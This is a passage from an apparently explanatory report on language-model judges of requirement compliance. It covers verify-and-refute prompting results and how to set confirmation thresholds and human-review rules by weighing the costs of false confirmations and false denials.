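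In the extended version that Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) published under the same title, GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the SimpleQA answers with one pair of prompts, compared with about 20% for Claude models. Claude models could neither verify nor refute 30% of the answers, which almost never happened with GPT models. Allen and colleagues interpret the cases where a model did both as contradictions in what it knows. The prompts may also have contributed, because the model was told to look for supporting evidence rather than faults when verifying, and to build a case against the answer when refuting.

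The "neither" result could be especially useful in requirement checks when a design description doesn't address the requirement. But the models in this test answered from memory, so it is unknown how well they would distinguish a document that doesn't address a requirement from one that contradicts it.

### Choosing a threshold by what errors cost

Several remedies described earlier, including steering an attention head and RBCorr's adjustment of "yes" and "no", mainly move a judge's threshold for confirming that a requirement is met. The prompts that helped GPT-4o confirm more correct programs may do the same. Moving the threshold can be worthwhile even if the judge gets no better at telling met requirements from unmet ones, but the best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is.

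Suppose a judge gives a requirement a probability r of being met. Confirming it has an expected cost of (1 − r) times the cost of a false confirmation, and denying it has an expected cost of r times the cost of a false denial. Confirming is therefore cheaper when

r > cost of false confirmation / (cost of false confirmation + cost of false denial)

If a false confirmation is 20 times as bad as a false denial, the judge should confirm a requirement only when r is above about 95%.

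The share of met requirements matters too, because it affects how often each error can occur. Under the equal-spread version of signal-detection theory, the cheapest threshold is

c = ln[(1 − θ)k / θ] / d′

where k is the cost of a false confirmation divided by the cost of a false denial. The table applies this formula to a judge with a d′ of 1.53, the value for the imaginary judge of backup batteries. Each cell gives confirmation accuracy and then denial accuracy at the cheapest threshold.

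| Cost ratio k | Half of requirements met | 90% of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% / 78% | 99% / 25% |
| 5 | 39% / 97% | 87% / 65% |
| 20 | 12% / nearly 100% | 60% / 90% |

When most requirements are met and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold that minimizes total harm can leave denial accuracy at 25%. When missed faults are very harmful, as on a spacecraft, the best threshold is much stricter. Both kinds of error can be reduced together only if the model gets better at telling met requirements from unmet ones.

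Models' stated probabilities are often unreliable, so a tester may prefer to compare several prompts or veto rules on labelled cases. The expected cost per requirement is

θ(1 − q₁) × cost of false denial + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) × cost of false confirmation

The tester can calculate this for each option, using the share of requirements expected to be met in real use, and choose the option with the lowest value. Jain and colleagues instead chose their four-vote veto because it best estimated the overall share of valid comments. If a misleading comment harms a student much more than losing a useful one does, a rule requiring fewer vetoes might be better.

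If a person can review difficult cases, the cost of review also matters. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a false denial 5 and a false confirmation 100. If the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected cost when r is between 20% and 99%. By the rough GPQA figures above, asking a second question avoids about 19 errors per 100 cases but creates 41 reviews. The second question is worth asking if a review costs less than about 46% of what the average error costs, before counting the extra cost of running the model.
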